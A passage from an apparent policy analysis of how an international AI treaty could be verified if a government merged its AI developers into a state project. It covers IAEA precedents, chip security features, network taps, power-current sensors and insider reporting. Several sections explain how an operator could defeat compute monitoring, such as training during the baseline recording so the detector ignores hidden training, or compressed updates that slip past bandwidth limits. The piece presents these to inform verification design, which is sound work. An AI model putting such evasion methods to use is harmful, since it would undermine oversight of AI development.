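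An international inspectorate could also reduce the risk by telling member governments only whether a country was complying. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, the model for its inspection agreements, requires the agency to protect industrial secrets and other confidential information. But both governments have to believe that the inspectorate is impartial and that nobody has infiltrated it. Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the United States used the UN inspections in Iraq for its own intelligence, and a government guarding its best AI models would take those reports into account.

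### The exemption for submarine fuel

A treaty could also protect military secrets by exempting some military work from inspection, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear submarines. That treaty forbids most countries to make nuclear weapons but allows them other military uses of nuclear material, as VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, explains. Italy and Germany pressed for this allowance in the negotiations, according to Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's 1972 model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets out how a country can take uranium out of inspection for such a use.

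Rockwood, who was a lawyer at the IAEA for 28 years, describes the procedure for exempting nuclear material from inspection in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017). The country tells the IAEA what the activity is, confirms that it has not already promised to keep this material for peaceful purposes, and states that the material will not go into weapons. The country and the IAEA then agree on when inspection will stop and when it will resume. The country keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but the arrangement cannot require the IAEA to approve the military activity or receive "classified knowledge" of it.

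Carlson (2021) points out that the ban on nuclear weapons still covers the uranium in a submarine, but that the IAEA may be unable to check that nobody has diverted it.

Negotiators have also disagreed about when the exemption should begin. In the late 1980s, Canada wanted to send its own uranium abroad for enrichment and get it back as submarine fuel. Under one of Canada's options, inspection would have ended before the uranium left the country. IAEA officials wanted inspection to continue as late as possible, so that the exemption covered only the finished fuel. Canada dropped the submarine programme before it and the IAEA settled the matter.

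Brazil regards submarine propulsion as a peaceful use, so it insisted that its own agreement refer to "special procedures" instead of an end to safeguards.

No country had completed an arrangement under paragraph 14 by November 2026, more than 50 years after the IAEA published it. South Korea told the agency in September that it wanted to begin talks, and Australia and Brazil are negotiating, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. A Korean official said the main challenge was to protect military secrets while letting the IAEA verify that nobody diverts the fuel.

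Other governments want a say in these talks. China argued in November that the IAEA's board and all its member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel (VOA, *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*). In September, Britain had defended confidential negotiations on behalf of itself, Australia and the United States (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). If an AI inspectorate and Washington agreed confidentially on which chips to exempt, Beijing would have to trust both.

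Paragraph 14 exempts material based on its use, regardless of who owns it. An AI treaty with a similar clause might let a country exempt 100,000 H100e used for military work if it reported the number and types of chips. A private company working for the armed forces could claim the exemption too. But if a state project served the military throughout, the government could argue that all of the project's chips qualified. The effect of the exemption would depend heavily on whether it covered particular data halls or the whole organisation.

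Under the nuclear rules, a country can't use paragraph 14 for material it has promised the IAEA it will use only for peaceful purposes. By analogy, a government that had imported chips on the condition that it use them only for civilian work would have to leave them under inspection.

Exempting chips from inspection would be riskier than exempting submarine fuel. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment when it comes back under inspection, but a returned chip carries no record of what it was used for while exempt. If the government had used it to train a forbidden model, the weights would be stored elsewhere.

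### The dispute over Parchin

The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran. Inspectors visited parts of the complex twice in 2005 and found no sign of nuclear material, but they did not enter the building that later drew suspicion.

By 2011, the IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in that building to contain explosions. In early 2012 the agency asked to visit, and Iran refused, saying that Parchin was an ordinary military site that its inspectors had already visited. Over the following months, satellite images showed demolition, soil removal and new asphalt around the building.

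Iran allowed access in September 2015, three and a half years after the request. Iranian technicians collected samples while the IAEA monitored them, and the agency's director general then walked through the empty building. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove anything. The IAEA concluded that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

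Parchin was a military site, so Iran could give a plausible reason for refusing inspectors whether or not it was guilty. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal with perfect transparency might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept, because access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack.

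The Iran nuclear deal included a procedure for disputed sites that let Iran delay access for up to 24 days. That delay may be acceptable for uranium, which leaves traces, but a government could remove a few thousand chips from a data center in much less time. If an AI treaty allowed a similar delay at military sites, inspectors would need some way to watch the exits while they waited.

Even access that a country has already granted can end. In September 2026, the IAEA's director general said his inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June (*AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026)). The agency had lost track of nuclear material that Iran had previously declared.

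### Whether secrecy follows ownership

State ownership makes secrecy easier in the United States. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or has commissioned it. After a merger, most of a laboratory's research would immediately meet that test and could be classified. To classify an independent company's research, the government would usually need a contract with the company or a new law. Nuclear weapons designs are an exception, because the law treats them as secret no matter who produces them.

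Private American defence companies have built secret aircraft under government contract for decades, in guarded buildings with vetted staff. An AI company that did most of its work for the military could become equally closed. A foreign inspector would then face both the state's secrecy and the company's right to refuse consent, and might be worse off than at a government laboratory.

President Trump's main order on advanced AI does not go nearly that far. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to set up a classified process for assessing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it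 to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no power to require a licence, and it does not classify any private laboratory's research, staff or buildings.

The government's tests are secret under this order, but the laboratories' owners still decide how open to be. Some secrecy could spread to the laboratories anyway. If a company took part, government files would contain details of its models, and officials could classify their own findings about them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding so much sensitive information could become a target for attackers. It also describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that tells defence and intelligence agencies to help industry improve the security of its data centers.

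The administration can also control a private model without owning its developer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

If the government had already closed private laboratories to outsiders, merging them into a single state project would make inspection harder mainly by putting more secrets in one place and removing any company that might prefer openness. But it would also remove one obstacle, a company's right to refuse inspectors.

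### Whether a government in a race would let inspectors in

A government that can admit inspectors may not want to, especially if it created its project to beat a rival. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, concentrates on protecting an American project from Chinese spying and sabotage. Officials who share that concern would see a Chinese inspector as someone the facility's security is meant to keep out.

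In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the same fears but reach the opposite conclusion. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Its rivals would then have good reason to attack the project before it finished. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overpower their own country's democracy. A government that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it thought others were racing.

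Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one side gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which contradicts the game they describe, so the calculation below gives it to the side that races. A government should then hold back if its confidence that the other side is doing so is at least

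d ÷ (8 + d)

where d is how much worse it is to be left behind than to race together. The 8 is what a government gains by holding back when the other side does too, 10 instead of 2. With these payoffs, d is 1 and the government needs to be only 11 percent confident. Even poor inspections could provide that.

But a government that expects superintelligence to decide who rules the world would not give being left behind a score of 0. The confidence it needs changes a great deal if that score is −100:

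| Score if left behind | Score if both race | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| −100 | 1 | 93% |
| −100 | −50 | 86% |
| −100 | −90 | 56% |
| −100 | −99 | 11% |

Shared danger makes a race look worse, so governments would accept somewhat less accurate inspections. But the effect is small until leaders believe that a race would be almost as disastrous as losing one. A government that saw a race as merely very dangerous would still want inspectors to be right most of the time.

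Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If both outcomes are equally bad, a government that puts its own survival first will go ahead. Inspections could change that decision by lowering the estimated chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

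The shared danger could also make governments accept more intrusive inspections. Katzke and Futerman argue that a treaty on superintelligence would be so valuable that states would tolerate a relatively high risk of revealing secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, this means a larger S. If S rises from 2 to 3 in the example of the merged project, the minimum chance of detection falls from 75 percent to 43 percent. If the government also tolerated an exposure score of 50 instead of 40, inspectors could again enter the halls and count the chips.

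Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Domestic politics may matter as much as the payoffs. In a recent book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a leadership change or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. A new government that inherited a state AI project might be more willing to open it to foreign inspectors than the government that built it.

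Katzke and Futerman argue for inspection, but they also expect rivals to consider attacking a superintelligence project's data centers. An inspector who learned where the power and cooling systems were vulnerable would have information that could help rivals plan such an attack. Katzke and Futerman reply that satellites can see the largest data centers anyway, but satellites can't see the equipment inside the buildings.

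Katzke and Futerman also recommend keeping the clusters that train superintelligence away from the chips that run AI for the military. This would lower the risk of each visit, as it did in the three-level example. They build on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which suggests that arms control is easiest when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not yet part of everyday military and economic life. Superintelligence could meet both conditions before anyone builds it. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could train such a system across many sites or with far fewer chips.

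A state project could easily separate training halls open to inspectors from closed military halls, because one command can decide which buildings do military work, while private companies would each have to rearrange their contracts. The separation would be harder to maintain. A government in a hurry would want to use every chip for its most urgent work, but it could no longer move work freely between the two kinds of hall. The training halls might stand partly idle while the armed forces waited for computing power.

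## Checking what the declared chips are used for

An inspector inside a data center can count the chips but can't see what they are running, because a rack used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The operator can provide a log of the jobs but could falsify it, so the monitoring state needs evidence of its own.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check what declared chips are used for: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure the chips from outside. All three would let the monitoring state test a declaration without taking copies of the models or data. Much of the research is about distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model), because a treaty might forbid large training runs but let companies keep serving users.

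### Security features inside the chip

In the first approach, the inspected state's own chips supply the evidence. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If the monitoring state has approved that software, each chip can record its jobs and sign certificates showing, for example, that certain code and data produced a certain model. Secure boot might also prevent the operator from deleting certificates or choosing not to create them. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let the monitoring state test a model without seeing its weights or showing the operator the test questions.

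Monitoring built into the chips would give the monitoring state more information than any other approach, because the others rely on inferring a chip's activity from outside. The chips could also block jobs that break the rules, which would make them useless at a hidden site.

Parts of this already exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips, or of the next generation, are robust. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Researchers also have to work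 out how the software would recognise a model or dataset that the operator had disguised.

### Devices that read traffic between chips

During a large training run, the chips constantly send each other updates. A device called a network tap copies a random sample of this traffic. The monitoring state can compare the sample with the declared job, or rerun the sampled part of the job on computers it trusts and see whether the results match.

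Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction f of the declared results are false and the monitoring state checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of a data center's results are false, checking 300 of them gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false result, whether the data center produces a million results a day or a billion. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, could check a data center of any size.

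Reruns work best when honest results match exactly. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the same model can give slightly different results if a chip adds the numbers in a different order. A cheating operator could then blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification*, which covers inference but not training, shows that Nvidia chips can reproduce an answer down to the last bit if the operator records a few details, such as how many requests the chip was handling at once, and the software avoids one class of operations.

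The taps are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record a cluster's traffic for both sides to verify later. A tap that reads everything passing between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign the connections, which are sometimes packaged with the chips. Taps farther from the chips are easier to add but capture less of the traffic. Neither kind is much use if the operator encrypts the traffic and keeps the key.

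### Sensors on the power supply

The third approach measures electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, estimates how much work the chips did, and compares that with the declared jobs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could use to add up a customer's computing:

compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

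By this formula, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed for 30 days perform about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. If the operator claims they ran at 30 percent, the declaration covers only 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and a quarter of the work stays hidden. Sensors could expose this because the chips would draw more power than the declared jobs need.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether electric current alone can reveal hidden training. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip answered prompts, sat idle or trained a small model. The detection software learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When short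 bursts of training alternated with inference, it caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If every chip in a 100,000-chip data center set off false alarms at that rate, one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. They could investigate only the longest alarms, or only those that many chips set off at once, but nobody has tested such a rule on a cluster.

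Earlier studies trained software on examples of forbidden work instead. Kimpson reports that the software in one of them, by Gargiulo and Kulp, could recognise training with 97 percent accuracy, even on unfamiliar families of models. One way of disguising the work cut the detection rate to between 48 and 88 percent, but a second test brought it back up to at least 98 percent.

Kimpson's method doesn't require inspectors to guess every disguise, but it needs a recording of permitted work made on the operator's own chips. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can cause the software to treat training as normal. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (about 90 seconds) to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The software then missed all of one kind of hidden training. It still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms, so an inspector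 who ran an ordinary test would have thought it was working.

The experiment also used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector, and assumed that the operator couldn't touch the probe.

### How far the technology has come

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress judged that no AI verification technology was mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on AI verification. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement immediately would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centers. Scher and Thiergart also expect most technical methods to need years of research, but they think more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

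Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme for an American-Chinese agreement, combines several of these methods to let data centers run finished models but not train new ones. Technicians would remove the fast network between racks, limit the speed of the slower one, and wipe the racks' memory from time to time. The monitoring state would rerun a random sample of the work.

The speed limit relies on text answers being much smaller than training updates. If each rack can send only 10 megabytes a second, sending an update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, takes about 28 hours. Scher and Thiergart find this kind of limit especially promising. Their example is groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones outside it, which would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code.

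But developers are learning to train with less communication. The 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B was trained with updates that were compressed 146-fold and sent only once every 30 steps. With the same method, a trillion-parameter model would send about 27 gigabytes each time, which would take 46 minutes at the speed limit. If 30 steps take five minutes to compute, the limit would make training about ten times slower but wouldn't stop it. The slowdown could be much larger for a frontier run, which might need thousands of copies of the model, while Covenant-72B used only 20.

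Frequent memory wipes would make such slow training harder, but they are not practical yet. In a first test by Amodo Design, which also hosted Kimpson's chip, a verified wipe of one rack took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Reruns can confirm that a certain program produced a certain result, but someone still has to decide whether that program was training a model. One proposal is to cap the data and computing that each job may use, because a large training run needs far more of both than producing a single answer does.

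The Institute for Progress wants the US government and industry to build a fully verifiable data center, to show that the parts work together on frontier models at an acceptable cost. It expects this to take a series of pilots and wants intelligence agencies to look for ways to cheat. It also proposes a contest in which each team gets a small cluster, makes mock agreements with the others, and can win prizes for cheating undetected or catching another team. This contest would test sensors against the kind of adaptive cheater that Kimpson left out.

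### What one owner can standardise

Nobody has studied how consolidation would affect these methods, but we can infer some effects from how they work. Suppose five companies each run their own software on the same four types of chip. A monitoring state that used Kimpson's method might need 20 sets of recordings for every kind of job. If a state project put the same software on all the chips, the monitoring state would need only four. The project could also choose software that makes answers easy to reproduce exactly, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has done in its V4 model.

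A state project would also make installation simpler. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might take a sensor or tap for every AI chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. A state project could order its staff to install the devices everywhere and design new data halls around them, while a regulator might have to settle the details with each company.

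A single operator would also remove one way to hide a large job. A customer who wants to stay under a limit on rented compute can split a job among several cloud providers, so that none of them knows its full size. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers would need to share information to catch this. In a state project, one office assigns all the work, so it knows each job's full size. If inspectors find a forbidden job, there is also no separate cloud provider and customer who can blame each other.

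Most of these gains don't require a merger. A government could require large data centers to use standard sensors and software, and the Institute for Progress's consortium is meant to get separate companies to work together on shared technology. A merger would mainly speed up standardisation, though the project would still inherit several generations of chips from the companies it absorbed.

Standardisation also makes a flaw in the sensor more serious, because state engineers who find a way to fool it can do so in every hall. If the halls used five different designs, the engineers would have to find a way to fool each one, but the monitoring state would also have to check all five for weaknesses.

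### What one owner controls

Every method depends on something the operator must not be able to change, such as the key inside a chip or the recording of permitted work. In a private industry, control may be split among a chipmaker that designs the security features, a cloud company that runs the building, and an AI developer that rents the chips. A developer who wanted to spoil a recording by training while it was being made might need the cloud company to ignore the training. In a state project that owned the building and employed the staff, one manager could order the staff to allow it. If the project also controlled the chipmaker, as the Chinese merger considered earlier would, it would design the security features used to certify its own work.

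Some of this loss would come before any merger. A government that had put private companies under security classification could press all of them to help with a deception. But each company would still have its own managers and engineers, so more people would have to agree to take part than in a single merged project.

Baker and colleagues design their methods for a monitoring state that trusts nobody on the site. Both governments would approve the same simple, open designs for sensors and taps. The inspected state could take apart a random sample to look for spying equipment, and the monitoring state could open sealed cases at random to look for tampering. Computers in a small, jointly guarded room could analyse the data, with the monitoring state supplying the machines and the inspected state controlling what information leaves.

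Such devices do not yet exist in a form that both governments could trust. If they did, and worked as intended, it would hardly matter who owned the data center. Until then, a monitoring state has to rely partly on the people and companies at the site, so consolidation would do the most damage to these checks in the early years of a treaty. The Institute for Progress's contest could shorten that period, but it depends on rival teams that want to catch each other, and a country that had merged its developers would have fewer of them.

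### When military and civilian uses look alike

The inspected state also has to be willing to install the devices. Vaynman and Volpe explain why governments accept close checks on some technologies and refuse them on others. They compared 24 weapons technologies, several of them in more than one period, on the two features mentioned earlier, which are how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is poor, and what they see reveals more about the rest of the state's armed forces and economy when integration is high.

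| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, recent drones: talks but no agreements |

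They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Of the five cases they place there, only biological weapons led to a treaty, and that treaty has no verification system.

A technology can move between these groups, as rockets did. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space missions and nuclear missiles. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of site to verify a freeze on missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, both countries were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on missile limits.

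The opposite happened with satellites. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans refused. Inspections might have settled the dispute, but by then the American military relied so heavily on satellites that the Reagan administration considered inspection an unacceptable risk.

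Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military AI will look like civilian AI and both will be everywhere. They suggest that governments limit how states use AI instead of what AI they may possess, though a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

Their forecast is too pessimistic for a treaty that limits the size of training runs. The limit would apply to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell the two apart, but they would have to tell training from inference, which Kimpson's probe could do under laboratory conditions. The integration problem would remain, since a tap that records forbidden training also records whatever else the chips are doing.

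### One model for everything, or separate halls

A state project would have both features of the dead zone if it trained one model and used it to sell services to banks, translate intercepted calls and plan missile strikes. All this work would run on the same chips, and the operator could switch a rack from banking to targeting in moments. A network tap in any data hall might record secret intelligence, so the government would have a strong reason to refuse one.

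Now suppose the government keeps military work at separate sites, much as Katzke and Futerman recommend. The main halls train models and serve civilian customers, and the armed forces run their own copies elsewhere. Inspectors would still need taps, sensors and reruns in the main halls, but these would record mostly commercial secrets, which would do the government less harm if exposed. The main halls would be roughly like nuclear power plants, where governments accept intrusive inspections because inspectors learn little about their military forces.

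The military halls would be outside these checks, and they could hold enough chips for a forbidden training run. If the project had a million H100e and put 150,000 of them in these halls, those chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day at 40 percent of their peak speed. They could reach a treaty cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run in about 20 days. Inspectors could check the other 85 percent of the project's compute, find nothing wrong, and still miss all of its forbidden work.

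Separation would also leave the use of legal models unchecked. The armed forces would probably want the best model from the main halls, and staff could carry its weights to a military site on a few storage drives and adapt it for weapons there. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a monitored data center, so that inspectors can account for every running copy. A project that supplied its models to the armed forces would need an exception to that rule, and inspectors would lose track of a model once it left.

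A speed limit on the connections between chips could close part of the gap. Inspectors could check and seal the cabling in a military hall without reading any traffic or code. The armed forces could still run models, but training a large one would become much slower. They would probably object, partly because some of their work, such as processing drone video, takes far more bandwidth than text. A limit high enough for video would also let training updates through more quickly.

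## What insiders, rival firms and journalists can reveal

Sensors might miss a forbidden training run in a military data centre, but the people who set it up would know about it. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to reach these people. Whistleblower programmes invite them to report a violation, interviews may lead them to reveal one by accident, and intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the inspected state's consent.

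### Protecting a witness from the government

An employee who reports a company can usually ask the government for protection. In a state project, the government is the employer and may also be breaking the treaty. It could film its staff and tamper with their computers, so even encrypted messages would not be safe. Baker and colleagues therefore propose meetings in person near the project's offices, in a building that the monitoring state guards. The treaty would require the inspected state to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not reveal who had reported something.

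Some employees who visit the building would know that a declaration was false without knowing that anyone had broken the rules. To find them, the inspected state could load its declarations onto a computer there. Each employee would read the parts about their own work, with a representative of each government seated where neither could see the screen. If the declaration lists a team as working on weather models in March, but a member remembers training a chatbot that month, the monitoring state learns of the mismatch without reading the declaration.

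The inspected state might send only loyal staff, or impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the people it sends against publications and social media, and testing whether they know what someone in their job should know. An impostor could also report the deception.

Witnesses need a reason to take the risk of reporting. Baker and colleagues mention asylum and cash rewards, which the US financial regulator already pays. Asylum would matter more under a state project, because someone who reports the state may have to leave the country rather than just find another employer. The government could still threaten relatives who stayed behind.

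To make the scheme tolerable, the two governments would agree in advance what the monitoring state may ask, and employees could not hand over models, data or code. The same limits would apply to interviews, where inspectors would look for contradictions between accounts. Employees could also support an honest government's claims. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protections as one of four ways to verify AI developers, and says they let staff vouch for their employers' claims. Baker and colleagues concede that a government might still defeat the scheme if its staff were loyal enough and each was told little enough.

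### How many people would know

Large AI projects involve fewer people than you would expect from their budgets. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who could report a violation, such as the technicians who maintain the data centers.

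The number of possible witnesses also depends on the violation. An undeclared data center needs builders, guards, equipment suppliers and accountants as well as researchers. A forbidden workload inside a declared data center could involve only the researchers, the officials who ordered it, the staff who manage the chips, and the engineers who fool the sensors. Insiders are therefore likely to be a better check on undeclared data centers than on forbidden workloads in declared ones. If a state project also took over the suppliers and builders, as the Chinese merger considered earlier would, most witnesses to an undeclared data center would work for the project too.

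The engineers who fool the sensors might be easy to identify. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and only a handful of very good groups that work on attacks. A monitoring state might be able to offer most of the leading researchers a private meeting.

### The witnesses a merger removes

A merger would remove outside experts, including those at rival companies. Forethought notes that competition can lead developers to scrutinise each other's systems. For example, a rival's engineers might notice that a new model must have required far more compute than its developer declared.

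Engineers also move between developers. They know what their old employer's chips were doing, and their new employer has little reason to protect the old one. If the state merged its developers into a single project, the nearest comparable job might be abroad.

If the project had a secret budget and worked only for the government, it would also have no investors or customers to serve as sources for journalists. A customer, for example, may notice that a service has slowed down because its chips are busy elsewhere. Because the buyer, the seller and the customs authorities were separate organisations, journalists could calculate how many of Megaspeed's chips were missing.

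Private companies are not reliably open either. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. An American employee who steals trade secrets for a foreign government can already get 15 years in prison, but passing defence secrets to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, death. Unless each country's law exempted reports to treaty inspectors, staff who made them in the meeting building would be committing a serious crime.

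A government can impose penalties for leaking by classifying a private company's work, without merging the company with others. Only the loss of rival firms comes from consolidation itself. Forethought suggests that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, which would keep some expertise outside the project. Those companies would learn a lot about the models but little about the project's chips.

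### More insiders who are less likely to talk

Suppose n people know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability p. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Whether a merger helps the monitoring state depends almost entirely on the expected number of reports, n × p, where n is the number of people who know and p is the chance that each of them reports. If a merger multiplies n by five, the monitoring state gains as long as p falls by less than a factor of five.

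Say there are five companies, each with 400 people who would know if their own company cheated. A merged project has 2,000.

| Arrangement | People who would know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 400 | 0.5% | 87% |
| Private company under classification | 400 | 0.02% | 8% |
| State project, equally secret | 2,000 | 0.02% | 33% |
| State project that tells only one team | 200 | 0.02% | 4% |

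The numbers are invented, but they separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of a merger. Secrecy cuts the chance of a report from 87 to 8 percent before any merger takes place. The merger then raises it to 33 percent, because more people share the secret. That increase disappears if the project confines the work to one team, which a single command can do more easily than five companies that have to cooperate.

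The formula also assumes that insiders decide independently, which is doubtful. They hear the same speeches about national survival, and they all notice when a colleague is arrested. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that everyone is too afraid to report anything, and that otherwise each of the 2,000 insiders has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting. Each insider's average chance of reporting is then 0.1 percent. If they acted independently at that rate, the chance of at least one report would be 86 percent. Because the fear would affect everyone at once, the chance is only 49 percent, and hiring more people could never raise it above 50 percent.

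More insiders also mean more mistaken or invented reports. If each of the 2,000 has a 0.05 percent chance of making a false accusation, the monitoring state has a 63 percent chance of receiving at least one. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only after someone has confirmed the claim. Inspectors would then use a report mainly to decide where to look, and its value would depend on whether the project let them in.

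### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War shows that a secret can be kept from some outsiders better than from others. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) puts the project's peak employment at about 125,000 people, but warns that this understates how many worked on it over the years. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of more than 500,000 over five years. Yet the American public learned of the project only on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

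Most of these people could not have reported much. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, only officials and top scientists knew what the project was for. In the model, n was therefore a small fraction of the workforce.

Even so, the official history records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes several clergymen in the South who preached in 1943 about the devastating energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. The history credits secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, the kind of shared motive that the independence assumption leaves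 out.

The press did not work out what the Manhattan Project was doing. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic research, and most complied. In 1945 the project hired William Laurence, a science reporter at The New York Times, to help write its announcements.

German and Japanese intelligence picked up rumours about the Manhattan Project but never got a spy inside. The Soviet Union got several, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history. The physicist Klaus Fuchs offered to spy for the Soviets in late 1941 and later sent them detailed bomb designs from the laboratory at Los Alamos. David Greenglass, an army machinist, and Theodore Hall, another physicist, also passed on secrets from there. None of the three knew about the others, so in one sense they acted independently. But all of them were communists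 who would hardly have volunteered for Germany, so the probability that an insider talks depends on which country would receive the information.

This is good evidence that a single large project attracts spies and can fail to keep them out. Moscow told its American offices to find sources inside the project, and had three at one site. But it first heard of the bomb from Britain in September 1941, probably through a civil servant, almost a year before the US Army set up its Manhattan district. In April 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. An AI project that stopped its researchers from publishing might reveal itself in the same way, unless the whole field had already stopped.

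Soviet espionage has serious drawbacks as a model for verifying a treaty. It worked in only one direction, since neither the Americans nor the British had an agent in Moscow during the war. The spies also took far more information than a monitoring state would need, and probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by 12 to 18 months. Security meant to prevent such theft would also stop agents who only wanted to confirm that a government was complying with the treaty.

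Intelligence can also be impossible to use in public. American codebreakers identified Hall from Soviet messages, but he denied everything under questioning, and the government would not reveal the codebreaking in court, so it never charged him. A monitoring state with a spy at a hidden data center would face the same problem.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union kept a large weapons programme hidden for much longer, and in peacetime. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and the following year set up Biopreparat, which claimed to make vaccines and other medical products but secretly developed biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said it had employed about 30,000 people at dozens of sites.

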